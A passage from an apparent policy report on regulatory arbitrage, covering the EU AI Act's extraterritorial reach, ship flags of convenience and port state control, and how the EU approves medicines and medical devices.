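The EU's capacity to enforce its rules is more doubtful. The AI Office has wide powers but, by outside estimates, too few staff. Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is a mixed precedent. It led to a €746 million fine against Amazon in 2021. But Siegmann and Anderljung also cite a report from the same year that almost all the major cases were unresolved among those referred to Ireland, where many technology companies have their European headquarters.

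The two expected the EU's rules to be among the strictest. They doubted that the United States would go further but thought China might, and China is now alone in requiring approval before launch. Such a rule is hard to export because a Chinese filing covers what a chatbot tells the Chinese public and has no value to customers in Brazil.

People in Europe will not move abroad to get a better chatbot, so a destination rule still covers the consumers it protects. But if complying made a model slower or more cautious, customers elsewhere, such as a buyer in India, could switch to a rival that never sells in the EU. A developer worried about this would want a separate version for Europe, and the last condition depends on whether it can make one.

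### Whether a developer can make a separate model for each market

Siegmann and Anderljung compare the cost of selling the compliant version everywhere with the cost of making a second version. Selling only the compliant version may lose some foreign customers and adds running costs such as extra human reviewers. Making a second version duplicates work, and how much depends on when the two versions split. A split at the training stage, which they call "early forking", is expensive because the developer loses the economies of scale that come from training once and selling to everybody. A late split costs very little. In 2019, for example, Tesla used a software update to restrict its driver-assistance system in Europe but not elsewhere.

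*A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (Frazier, 2025) makes the same point by comparing AI with pork. A Californian law on how farmers keep sows applies to pork sold in the state. Farmers around the country changed their practices, although they could have raised some pigs for California and others for everyone else. AI developers do not train a separate leading model for each state, so one state's rule on training changes the product for the whole country. Frazier counts this against state laws, but it helps a government worried about arbitrage, because the developer cannot avoid the cost of complying by serving other markets from somewhere else.

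The content of a rule therefore matters more than whether "AI" is divisible. A rule that forbids certain training data affects the single large training run, and so affects every user. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that X agreed to stop using European users' public posts to train its Grok model after the Irish data regulator took it to court. X presumably did not build a second Grok for other countries, in which case users there also got a model trained without those posts. By contrast, a developer can comply with a rule about what a chatbot may say by adding filters or a little extra training after the main run, and leave the original model in use elsewhere.

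Most of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as testing them and guarding the weights, fall into neither group. Stolen weights can be used anywhere, so good security in one country protects people in every country. Once a developer has paid for the tests, it would gain nothing by withholding the results from its engineers in other markets. For duties like these, the Brussels effect is close to automatic, provided the developer sells in Europe at all.

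Some developers have delayed or withheld models. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, 11 per cent were released late or not at all in the EU, and 7 per cent in the United Kingdom. Meta's rate in the EU was about 26 per cent. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mainly data protection law. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act was responsible, but the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's duties on models during the period they studied. Figueiredo (2026) reports that they cautioned that enforcement might still cause delays.

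The cases are evidence that developers withdraw from the European market, usually temporarily. The developers did not have to relocate to avoid European privacy rules, because they could launch elsewhere first and come to Europe when they were ready, or not at all. The study also found that the four companies did not delay or withhold any public release in the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026, which suggests that the cost of complying has fallen.

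The de jure Brussels effect, in which other countries copy EU law, looks weaker. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that few countries had copied the AI Act, with Peru the clearest case and only Canada and Brazil drafting something similar. Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025) concludes that the Act is better understood as one approach among several, from which governments can learn, than as a world standard. But a destination rule protects the people in its own market even if no other country adopts it.

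### Arbitrage and fragmentation

If every country relied on destination rules, developers would no longer benefit from moving, but they would face a different cost in each market. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) argue in *AI regulation* that governments and companies must trade off the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation into incompatible national rules.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the choice as a game played in turns. A government decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade, and evasion includes legal arbitrage as well as breaking the law. The government then either tolerates the evasion or extends its rule to conduct abroad and enforces it harder, which raises a and p in the formula. If it tolerates evasion, it keeps the companies, along with the products that do not comply. A company that finds the result too costly can leave the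 market, as Google and Meta left China.

Lancieri and colleagues see four possible outcomes when many governments regulate at once. Countries may keep different rules and tolerate some arbitrage, which works well if compliance is cheap. They may agree on common rules. One powerful market may set the standard for all, as the EU did when its rules led Apple to adopt USB-C chargers worldwide. Or each country may insist on its own rules regardless of the consequences, and companies then build separate products or abandon some markets.

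The last outcome is expensive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten countries each have a destination rule that costs $100 million to meet. If the rules match, one set of tests and documents satisfies all ten for $100 million. If they have nothing in common, the developer pays $1 billion, and it will drop any country where it earns less than $100 million. Moving saves nothing in either case. Mismatched rules mainly hurt people in small countries, who lose access, and small developers, who cannot spread the cost over many sales.

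Common rules avoid both problems, and Lancieri expects groups of like-minded countries to attempt them. Agreement is difficult because governments use AI rules to help their own industries. Lancieri and colleagues read President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which cancelled earlier safety measures, as an invitation to companies to move to the United States. They expect countries to insist on their own rules for computing and training data and to cooperate on other matters. They think a Brussels effect is unlikely in the near future.

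Some evidence supports this. Fritz and Giardini counted more than 450 policy and enforcement developments aimed at AI providers in a single year, with little coordination between governments. But more rules do not necessarily mean higher costs, and GovAI's figures show that the largest developers delayed fewer releases in Europe just as the AI Act's duties took effect. Lancieri and colleagues may be right about China but too pessimistic about the EU.

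Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* points out that fragmented rules create openings for arbitrage, because a company can operate from a permissive country and reach customers in a strict one through intermediaries. If the strict country's rule applies only to the intermediary, the developer keeps that market and its *a* falls back towards 0. A government that accepts the drawbacks of having its own rule can therefore still suffer arbitrage, unless the rule also applies to the developer.

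## Choosing the registry: flags of convenience in shipping

Shipowners have been choosing their regulator for about a century. A ship can change its flag without changing its owner, crew or route, so moving costs very little. Once the flag changes, the old country's rules usually stop applying on the open ocean. In the formula, both R and a are close to zero. Governments first tried to restrict who could use a flag, with little success. They then began inspecting foreign ships in their own ports, which has worked much better but misses ships that avoid those ports.

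### How a ship gets its nationality

Under Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, each country decides which ships may join its register and fly its flag. Under Article 92, a ship may sail under only one flag, and the country of that flag, called the flag state, has exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas, with a few exceptions. For example, a French warship has no general right to board a Liberian tanker in the middle of the Atlantic, even if the tanker looks unsafe.

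The flag state takes on duties in return. Article 94 requires it to keep a register and to control the ship in "administrative, technical and social matters". A qualified surveyor must examine the ship before registration and at intervals afterwards. The flag state must also make sure the officers are competent and the crew is large enough, and must hold an inquiry after a serious accident on the high seas. Its safety rules must conform to "generally accepted international regulations", which are mainly the conventions of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping.

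Flag states have much the same safety rules on paper, but they differ in how strictly they enforce them, what they charge, how they tax shipping profits and whether they let owners hire crew from anywhere. Many national registries accept only ships with local owners, and some reserve crew jobs for citizens. An open registry accepts foreign owners, and critics call its flag a flag of convenience when the owner has little or no real connection with the country.

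To switch registries, an owner typically forms a company in the new country and sends the new registry the company's papers, proof that the old registry has deleted the ship, and the safety certificates. The registry's staff mostly check documents, so entry in the register is close to pure registration. Private classification societies, which the owner pays, do most of the physical surveys, as the American Bureau of Shipping did for the *Ever Given*.

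### Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands

Panama opened its register to foreign owners after the First World War. In 1922 an American company moved two passenger liners to the Panamanian flag, largely to keep serving alcohol during Prohibition. Edward Stettinius, a former US Secretary of State, founded a company in 1948 to run a similar registry for Liberia. *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) attributes the growth of these flags after the Second World War to lower taxes and lighter rules. Trade unions objected that the flag states would not control the ships properly.

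The company that Stettinius founded left Liberia after the country's president, Charles Taylor, demanded more money than it would pay. It then concentrated on the registry of the Marshall Islands, which it runs from Reston, Virginia. Another private firm runs Liberia's registry from Dulles, a few miles away.

At the start of 2026, Liberia's registry had about 18 per cent of the world's shipping capacity of 2.5 billion deadweight tons (the weight ships can carry), Panama's had 14 per cent and the Marshall Islands' had 13 per cent, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport*. The countries whose companies own the most ships are different.

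| Country of the owner | Million deadweight tons | Country of the flag | Million deadweight tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 397 | Liberia | 447 |
| China | 377 | Panama | 350 |
| Japan | 243 | Marshall Islands | 318 |

Choosing a foreign flag is normal in shipping. European owners control about 36 per cent of the world fleet, but only 16 per cent of it flies a European flag. According to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, only 789 ships fly the Greek flag. Estimates of the share under open flags vary with the definition and the measure, and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho puts it above 70 per cent of tonnage.

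### The safety record of open registries

Owners don't seem to choose flags only to escape enforcement. If they did, open registries should have much worse ships than national ones. Tony Alderton and Nik Winchester, of the Seafarers International Research Centre in Cardiff, tested this in 2002 by comparing the casualty records of different flags from 1997 to 1999. Open registries did worse as a group, but they varied a great deal. Some long-established open registries had records close to those of national flags, while recent entrants were among the worst.

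Such a comparison cannot separate the effect of the flag from that of the ships that choose it. A registry that accepts 30-year-old cargo ships will have more accidents than one that accepts new container ships, even if its officials are equally strict. But this distinction matters less to people who live on the coast, since a registry that attracts bad ships and lets them stay is a problem either way.

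More recent measures favour the big open registries. The International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' trade association, scores flags on 19 criteria, including their inspection records and the treaties they have joined. The five largest open registries (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) had no more than one negative mark each, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). The association is not neutral, because its members use these flags heavily, but port inspection records are public and the inspectors work for other governments.

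Those records are mostly good. Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, reported that Panama was on the middle "grey list" of the European inspection authorities and on the top "white list" of their Asia-Pacific counterparts. Different ships visit the two regions, and inspectors may differ in strictness, so neither list is conclusive evidence of the quality of Panama's fleet.

Evidence on crews is weaker. The International Transport Workers' Federation, a union body that campaigns against flags of convenience, counted 312 ships in 2024 whose owners had abandoned their crews, usually without pay. Most of these ships flew flags on the federation's list of flags of convenience. But more than half of the world's merchant ships fly open flags, and abandoned ships tend to be old and nearly worthless. The count does not compare ships of the same age, size and trade, so it cannot show that the flag is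 to blame.

The large registries have a commercial reason to maintain good inspection records. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026), a trade feature, describes growth concentrating in the flags shipowners trust most, which compete on round-the-clock service, predictable prices and inspection record. In *Flagging Standards* (2006), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre found that open registries raised their standards when low standards shut their ships out of something valuable, such as a port or a market.

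As with Delaware and Nevada, some registries compete on reliability and others on leniency. But a shipowner who picks a lax flag, unlike a founder who picks lax company law, would lose little if ports, insurers and customers did not check.

### Why the "genuine link" failed

Article 91 also requires a "genuine link between the State and the ship," which seems to forbid flags of convenience but has had almost no effect.

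The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that drafts treaties, introduced the phrase "genuine link" in 1956 to ensure that flag states could control their ships. One common proposal was that nationals of the flag state should own most of the ship, but countries' practices differed so much that the commission left the term undefined. Its draft made the link a condition for other countries to recognise a ship's nationality, but the conference that adopted the 1958 Convention on the High Seas dropped that condition, and the 1982 convention did not restore it.

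In 1960 the International Court of Justice considered whether a country's rank as a ship-owning nation depended on the ships registered under its flag or the ships its nationals owned. The treaty that set up the International Maritime Organization's predecessor reserved seats on its safety committee for the "largest ship-owning nations", and the members had left out Liberia and Panama. The court advised that registered tonnage was the right measure, so the members had chosen the committee wrongly.

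The decisive case on the genuine link was *Saiga (No 2)*, which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea decided in 1999. Guinea had arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. Guinea argued that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality, because Saint Vincent had no control over the owner or operator. The tribunal held that the link requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties, and that other countries cannot use it to challenge a registration. A country that thinks a flag state is neglecting a ship may report the problem to that same state, which must then investigate.

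Cavalcanti de Mello Filho nevertheless defends that part of the result. He argues that a ruling for Guinea could have put the nationality of thousands of ships in doubt, because most of the world's tonnage is under open flags. He also argues that ownership is a poor guide to whether a state can control a ship. The Marshall Islands has few resources at home, but its registry can rely on offices in major ports, reputable classification societies and the power to remove bad ships from the register.

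The United Nations Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships (1986) would have required each flag state to provide for its nationals to take part in either owning or crewing its ships, and to have a maritime administration able to enforce the rules. It has never come into force, because it needed 40 countries with at least a quarter of the relevant world tonnage to join and only about 15 have. Open registries would have lost some of their fees by ratifying it, and many traditional maritime countries had shipowners who saved money by using those registries. Even in force, it would have left each government to judge how much national ownership or crewing was sufficient.

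An AI rule that required developers to have a "real" presence in the country that licenses them would face the same difficulty as the "genuine link" requirement in shipping. A company can easily open an office and appoint a few local directors, and any stricter test would need the agreement of countries that profit from a loose one. *Flags of Convenience* (1978), an article in the *McGill Law Journal*, argued that the dispute over the link mattered less than making every ship meet minimum standards, whatever its flag.

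### Port state control

European governments took up that approach after the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany in March 1978 and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. In January 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control. They agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and share the results. A port is part of a country's territory, so the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction on the high seas does not prevent these inspections. Other regions have since set up eight similar arrangements, and the US Coast Guard runs its own inspection program.

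The Paris system starts by choosing which ships to inspect. Under rules dating from 2011, a shared database rates each ship's risk from its type and age, the records of its flag, classification society and managing company, and the faults found in its past inspections. A high-risk ship is due for inspection every five to six months, a standard one every 10 to 12 months and a low-risk one every two to three years. A ship's flag therefore affects how often it loses time to inspections.

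An inspector then goes aboard, checks the certificates and walks round the ship. If something suggests that the ship or crew falls short of the rules, such as an expired certificate or a badly corroded deck, the inspector looks more closely and may test the fire pumps, order a lifeboat drill or check the crew's hours of rest. The inspector sets a deadline for repairing minor faults. If the ship is a clear danger to its crew, other ships or the sea, the inspector detains it until the owner fixes the fault. The port informs the flag state, and the owner pays for the repairs and the delay.

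Repeated detention can lead to a ban from every port in the region. Under the 2011 rules, a ship is banned after a third detention within three years if its flag is on the black list, or within two years if its flag is on the grey list. The first ban lasts at least three months, and later ones are longer, up to permanent exclusion. A ship under a white-listed flag is not banned for the same number of detentions, which gives owners a reason to avoid registries on the grey and black lists.

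The lists come from a statistical test. The authorities count a flag's inspections, N, and its detentions over three years, and treat 7 per cent as the ordinary detention rate. They then allow for chance:

Black list limit = 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

White list limit = 0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

A flag with more detentions than the first limit goes on the black list, one with fewer than the second goes on the white list, and the rest are grey. A flag with 1,000 inspections goes on the black list with 84 or more detentions and on the white list with 56 or fewer. With 100 inspections, the thresholds are 12 and 2. To reach the white list, a registry with 100 inspections therefore needs a detention rate of 2 per cent or less, while one with 1,000 needs 5.6 per cent or less. The method is statistically reasonable, but it makes it harder for a new registry to compete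 on quality.

A country that has not joined a safety convention has no duty to apply it to its ships. Under the principle of "no more favourable treatment", the conventions therefore require port states to hold ships from such countries to the same standards as other ships, so an owner gains nothing in port by choosing a flag whose government stayed out of the treaty. Port inspectors judge a flag by the ships that arrive, whereas aviation authorities audit whole countries.

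Port inspectors enforce agreed international standards, so France cannot use inspections to impose its own stricter design rules on a visiting ship. They also see only ships that call at their ports, and an owner can send a substandard ship to regions where inspections are rarer or less strict.

### Whether inspection makes ships safer

Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff studied about 4,000 inspections that Swedish officials carried out between 1996 and 2001. In a 2008 article, they found that the number of faults on a ship fell by roughly three-fifths by its next inspection. However, an owner might fix what inspectors check and neglect everything else.

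Accidents are a better test. Sabine Knapp and Philip Hans Franses combined more than 180,000 inspections from several regions with casualty records for 1999 to 2004, and estimated in 2007 that one inspection reduced a ship's chance of a very serious casualty, such as a sinking, by around 5 per cent. Inspectors target risky ships, so a simple comparison would make inspected ships look more dangerous, and the estimate depends on how well the model adjusted for this. Ships are inspected many times during their working lives, so the combined effect could be larger.

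The share of Paris inspections that ended in detention fell from about 9.5 per cent in 2000 to under 5 per cent in 2005. Stricter port inspection probably contributed, as did other changes, including the phasing out of single-hulled oil tankers after two disasters, but the figures alone cannot show how much each mattered. Still, the detention figures are consistent with the casualty study. Port state control is probably the best evidence from any industry that governments can limit arbitrage without first agreeing on who may register where.

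Port inspection depends on ships having to come to port and on inspectors sharing a common standard, which is set out in conventions that nearly all shipping countries have joined. An AI developer that wants European or Chinese customers is in a similar position to a ship that has to come to port. But no treaty sets a safety standard for frontier models, so an AI office that inspected foreign models today would be applying its own country's rules.

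### Insurers and charterers

Private companies add to the pressure. A group of 12 mutual associations, known as P&I clubs, insures about nine-tenths of the world's ocean-going tonnage against liability for harm such as oil spills and injuries. The clubs generally require a ship to stay approved by a recognised classification society. An oil-pollution treaty also requires tankers carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil to have a certificate proving they are insured. Without it, a tanker may not lawfully use the ports of the many countries that have joined the treaty.

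Charterers, the companies that hire ships, also check them. Since 1993 the big oil companies have shared reports from their own tanker inspections, and since 2000 a public database called Equasis has shown port inspection results. The major oil companies may all refuse to hire a tanker with a bad report, even if it is still legally registered.

Liability gives charterers another reason to check ships. The *Erika*, a Maltese-flagged tanker, broke up off Brittany in December 1999 while carrying fuel oil for the French oil company Total. Despite the ship's foreign flag, French courts convicted Total of pollution because it had been careless in checking the ship before accepting it, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012. A large buyer of AI services, such as a hospital or a bank, could check models in a similar way, but only if it had inspection reports and faced some liability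 for ignoring them.

Private checks work because most owners want mainstream insurance and mainstream customers. An owner who can do without both escapes them.

### Changing flag before scrapping

Ship recycling shows how a rule can fail when it depends on a flag that the owner is free to change. Many old ships are scrapped on beaches in South Asia, where workers cut them up by hand and oil and asbestos can escape. The EU Ship Recycling Regulation, whose main duties took effect at the end of 2018, requires large ships flying an EU member state's flag to be scrapped at a yard that the European Commission has approved. The Commission's list then included no yards in India, Bangladesh or Pakistan, where yards generally pay more for old ships.

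Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Greek-flagged ship contains 15,000 tonnes of steel. A South Asian yard offers $450 a tonne and an approved yard $300, so the rule costs the owner $2.25 million. Changing the flag costs $50,000. The EU duty no longer applies once the flag changes, so a is 0. The ship will never call at a European port again, so the threat of exclusion has no effect and L is 0 too.

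Gain = $2.25m × (1 − 0) − $0.05m − 0 = $2.2 million

The owner often sells the ship to a middleman known as a cash buyer, who pays at once, registers it under a new flag and sends it to be scrapped. The NGO Shipbreaking Platform, which campaigns against beaching, has repeatedly found that flags such as Comoros, Palau and Saint Kitts and Nevis are common among ships on their way to be scrapped and rare among ships in service. The change of flag is real, so this is arbitrage rather than evasion. EU rules on exporting waste may still apply if the ship leaves a European port after its owner has decided to scrap it, but prosecutors have to prove what the owner intended when it left.

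A 2016 study for the European Commission, by the consultancies Ecorys and DNV GL and the Erasmus School of Law, proposed that every ship calling at an EU port, under any flag, should need a recycling licence and pay into a fund. The owner would get the money back only if the ship ended up at an approved yard. Changing the flag would gain nothing, because the owner would already have paid. The Commission did not propose such a law.

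A newer treaty, the Hong Kong Convention, came into force in June 2025 and covers recycling yards as well as ships. India, Bangladesh and Pakistan have all joined, so yards there need authorisation regardless of a ship's flag. Campaigners object that the treaty still permits beaching.

The European rule failed because its duty fell due too late, and AI rules could repeat the mistake. A developer about to leave a market, or to publish a model's weights, has little reason to fear exclusion. A duty that fell due earlier, while the developer still wanted access to the market, would be harder to escape.

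### False registries and the shadow fleet

Some owners fly a false flag instead of choosing a real registry, meaning that the ship's registration, or the whole registry, is fraudulent. The Democratic Republic of the Congo first raised the problem at the IMO in 2017, reporting about 73 ships that were fraudulently using its flag, according to the IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships*. The IMO had counted 529 falsely flagged ships by April 2026 and 587 by November, as Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*.

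The Maritime Executive's *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together* (2026), an IMO statement, describes operators of fake registries who build convincing websites, issue forged certificates and pose as agents of real maritime authorities. Tonga has not run an international registry for more than 20 years, yet at least 12 tankers in the sanctions-evading trade broadcast that they were Tongan in early 2026, according to Infomarine's *Flag states rush to flush out fake registries*. This is evasion because the owner lies about the flag, although some owners may not know that the registry they paid was fake.

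Much of the demand comes from the "shadow fleet", the mostly old tankers that carry oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela in breach of sanctions. It grew after Western governments put a price cap on Russian crude oil at the end of 2022. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites an estimate by the insurer Allianz that the fleet has about 600 tankers, roughly 17 per cent of the world's total. These ships avoid the ports, insurers and charterers that discipline other ships. Some fly established open flags, but several large registries have removed or refused shadow-fleet ships at the request of governments that impose sanctions. Gambia struck 71 tankers off its register in November 2025. A ship that loses a real flag may turn to a false one, so stricter registries can increase the number of false flags.

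A false flag exposes a ship's owner to enforcement, because a ship without a valid registration has no nationality and therefore no flag state that can object. Article 110 of the Law of the Sea Convention lets a warship board a ship on the high seas if there is good reason to suspect that it is stateless. On 1 December 2026 an EU naval force used this power to board the *Soufia 1*, a tanker under EU sanctions, in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it had no nationality. In November 2026 the United States also sanctioned people and companies that it accused of running fraudulent registries for Iran's shadow fleet, according to Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Targets Fraudulent Ship Registries Used by Iran's Shadow Fleet*.

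Boarding ships seems to reduce the use of false flags, at least in European waters. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a think tank that tracks Russian oil, found 113 shadow-fleet ships that sailed under false flags at some point between January and September 2025. The Maritime Executive's *IMO passes major reform of ship registration process* (2026) reports that they carried oil worth $5.4 billion. The number of falsely flagged ships at any one time peaked at 101 in October 2025 and had fallen to 45 by the end of June 2026, after European authorities boarded and detained 13 tankers in six months, according to FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026). The IMO's worldwide total of such ships rose over much of the same period, but it covers every kind of ship and depends on which cases governments report.

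Many of the sanctioned tankers kept trading. A growing number moved to the Russian registry, which gives them a valid nationality and a government that does not want to stop them. Other navies can no longer board them for being stateless, so the crackdown has partly replaced false flags with a real one that is harder to challenge. These ships may even have the "genuine link" that the 1982 convention requires.

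The IMO has so far responded only with advice. In April 2026 its legal committee approved guidelines advising registries to verify owners and documents more carefully. *IMO LEG 114* (2026), from the shipowners' association BIMCO, notes that the guidelines are not binding, and Port Technology's *IMO adopts guidelines to tackle false flag operations* adds that no binding international framework governs ship registration. The guidelines do nothing to keep a registry that checks its customers from losing some of them to one that does not.

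Cavalcanti de Mello Filho wants governments to go further. He distinguishes flag states that are unable to control their ships from those that are unwilling, and calls registries that knowingly shelter the shadow fleet "flags of deceit". He argues that a flag state's exclusive jurisdiction comes with the responsibility to keep order on its ships, and that if a state plainly refuses that responsibility, other countries should be free to disregard its jurisdiction, though the ship would keep its nationality.

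That would let coastal states act against the worst registries without reopening the question of who may own a ship. But unwillingness is hard to prove, as he concedes, and the *Saiga* judgment is an obstacle. A government could also call a rival's registry deceitful as a pretext for stopping its trade. Port state control has less of this problem because it rests on published standards and on faults an inspector can point to. But the alternatives for a tanker that never enters a strict port are to persuade its flag state or to challenge the flag.

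## Choosing the approver: medicines and medical devices

A shipowner can escape a country's rules by changing flag, but a drug maker that moves abroad still needs approval wherever it wants to sell. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees every drug sold in the United States, wherever a company makes it. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, 73 per cent of the plants making active ingredients for the American market and 52 per cent of those making finished drugs were overseas by March 2021. Moving production saved those companies money without freeing them from American rules. In the formula for when moving pays, a is close to 1, and L is very large because the United States is the most lucrative market for medicines.

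FDA approval is a licence, because a company may not sell a new drug without it. The company first tests the drug on a small group of people to check safety and dose (Phase 1), then on patients with the disease (Phase 2), then on a larger group (Phase 3). FDA reviewers generally have ten months to examine the results for a standard application and six for a priority one.

In the European Union, a company can still often choose which national agency assesses its medicine, and a medical device maker chooses the private firm that certifies its devices. Companies everywhere can choose where to run their trials.

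### Choosing the reference country in the European Union

The EU has one route that gives the applicant no choice of assessor. Under the centralised procedure, which began in 1995, a company applies to the European Medicines Agency for a single approval valid in every member state. The agency selects two teams from national regulators to assess the drug, as *Current european regulatory perspectives on insulin analogues* describes. A committee with a delegate from each member state then makes a recommendation, and the European Commission decides.

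Most medicines in the EU take a route other than the centralised procedure, which produced 104 recommendations for approval in 2025 (The Pharma Letter, *Decline in number of EU meds recommended for approval in 2025*, 2026). *An analysis of marketing authorisation applications* (Ebbers, Langedijk and colleagues, 2015) counted 10,392 completed applications by the two main alternatives between 2006 and 2013, or about 1,300 a year. Generic copies of existing medicines made up 78 per cent of them.

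In the decentralised procedure, a company applies to several countries at once and names one of them as the reference member state. That country's agency assesses the medicine and sends its report to the others. If they accept the assessment, each grants its own national approval. The mutual recognition procedure works similarly, except that the reference country has already approved the medicine and the others have 90 days to recognise its decision.

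A country can refuse only if it sees a "potential serious risk to public health". A group of national agencies then has 60 days to reach agreement. If the group fails, the European Medicines Agency's committee gives an opinion, and the Commission issues a decision that binds every country involved.

| Route | When companies use it | Who chooses the assessor | What other countries can do |
|---|---|---|---|
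| Centralised | Compulsory for cancer drugs, biological medicines and several other groups | European Medicines Agency | Vote in the agency's committee |
| Decentralised | The medicine has no EU approval and the company wants several countries | The company | Object to a serious risk |
| Mutual recognition | One country has already approved the medicine | The company, when it chose where to apply first | Object to a serious risk |
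| National | The company wants one country only | The company | Nothing, since the approval has no effect elsewhere |

A company using the decentralised procedure chooses both its examiner and the countries that can object, because a country that receives no application has no say. Ebbers and colleagues found that applications that failed after a dispute had involved a median of 5.5 countries, against 8 for those that succeeded. One explanation they offer is that companies expecting objections file in "strategically selected Member States". They also suggest that a company facing objections may withdraw and try again elsewhere.

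Companies do not seem to seek out weak agencies, though. Five countries with large or experienced regulators (the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, Britain and Sweden) were the reference for 69 per cent of the approvals in the official index. An applicant might prefer such an agency because it has specialists available, works quickly, or produces reports that other countries trust. Agencies also have a reason to attract the work, because it brings in fees. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Den decentrale anerkendelsesprocedure 2025* (2025) reports Denmark's share of new decentralised procedures as 6 per cent (43 procedures) in the first half of 2025.

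Countries disputed fewer applications as the system matured, referring 14.5 per cent to the group of national agencies in 2006 and 1.6 per cent in 2013. Ebbers and colleagues think applicants may have learned to prepare better applications or to avoid difficult countries. Of the 377 disputes in the whole period, 70 ended in refusal or withdrawal, and the rate varied greatly by reference country. When Denmark had done the assessment, 29 of 54 disputed applications failed, compared with 4 of 81 for the Netherlands and none of 37 for Sweden. Failure at this stage usually means that other countries' objections prevailed over a favourable assessment, so Denmark's figure suggests that the check works. The rates may also differ because the countries handled different kinds of medicine.

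The EU made the centralised route compulsory for new substances against diseases such as cancer, HIV and diabetes, and for all biological medicines, gene and cell therapies and drugs for rare diseases. The main reason is probably that few national agencies have enough specialists to judge all of these. The rule also prevents companies from choosing their assessor for the products where an error would be hardest to detect. A lenient assessment does less harm for a generic, which copies a drug that doctors have prescribed for years. Mutual recognition of AI sandboxes, by contrast, would let developers choose the assessor for products with no such track record.

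### Private assessors for medical devices

The EU regulates devices such as pacemakers and artificial hips differently. For all but the simplest, the manufacturer hires a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to check devices against EU law. Once the body certifies the device, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on it and sell it throughout the EU. In 2012 there were 78 notified bodies, most of them private companies, and a manufacturer could hire one from any country. The bodies therefore competed for business from the firms whose devices they assessed, much as the classification societies that survey ships do.

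The scandal most often cited against this system involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled breast implants with industrial-grade silicone. More than 400,000 women worldwide received them, according to *EU postmarket surveillance plans for medical devices*. Doctors began reporting unusually high rupture rates in 2007, but the French regulator did not act until 2010, as *Poly Implant Prothèse silicone breast implants* recounts. PIP's notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, audited the company's quality system and documents, but PIP staff hid the industrial gel before the auditors came.

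A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013. The case is weak evidence against letting manufacturers choose their notified body, because another one following the same rules would probably have missed the gel too. But it does show how little those rules required. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices, although it had to act if it saw evidence of a problem.

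Hip implants provide better evidence about differences between approvers. In evidence to a British parliamentary committee, the medical journal BMJ (2012) listed devices that the EU had allowed onto the market and the FDA had rejected. They included the PIP implant and the ASR, an artificial hip whose metal surfaces rubbed together and shed particles into the surrounding tissue. But a related version of the ASR reached American patients through a quicker route for devices similar to ones already on sale.

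In 2012 the BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* tested the notified bodies. Experts wrote a technical file for a fictitious hip implant, modelled on one that its maker had recalled on safety grounds. Reporters posing as staff of a Chinese manufacturer then approached 14 of the 78 notified bodies. Bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic gave the hip provisional approval, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. One representative told the reporters that the notified body was on the manufacturer's side, not the patients', and the fee depended partly on whether the hip passed.

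Cohen's *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (2012) describes a sales pitch in Seoul by a firm that called itself the "exclusive partner" of a Czech notified body. The firm had more than 1,000 clients, and its staff all but guaranteed access to the European market. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that two bodies in Turkey, which also issues CE marks, said they would loosen requirements to speed up approval. The Korean firm replied that it complied with the law. SGS, another certifier named in the story, said its technical review would have caught the fault in the hip.

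A provisional approval is not a certificate, and an imaginary hip could never have completed the process. Salespeople may also have promised more than the engineers would have allowed. But a manufacturer with a bad product needs only one careless assessor. If each of n bodies has a chance e of wrongly certifying a particular device, and their mistakes are independent, a manufacturer that tries them all succeeds with probability

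1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Suppose each assessment body has a 2 per cent chance of approving a bad device. A manufacturer that can try 78 bodies in turn will get the device approved 79 per cent of the time. Cutting the number of bodies to 20 lowers that figure to 33 per cent, and cutting the error rate to 0.5 per cent while keeping all 78 has almost the same effect. Limiting the manufacturer to two attempts does far more, lowering the figure to 4 per cent even with 78 bodies.

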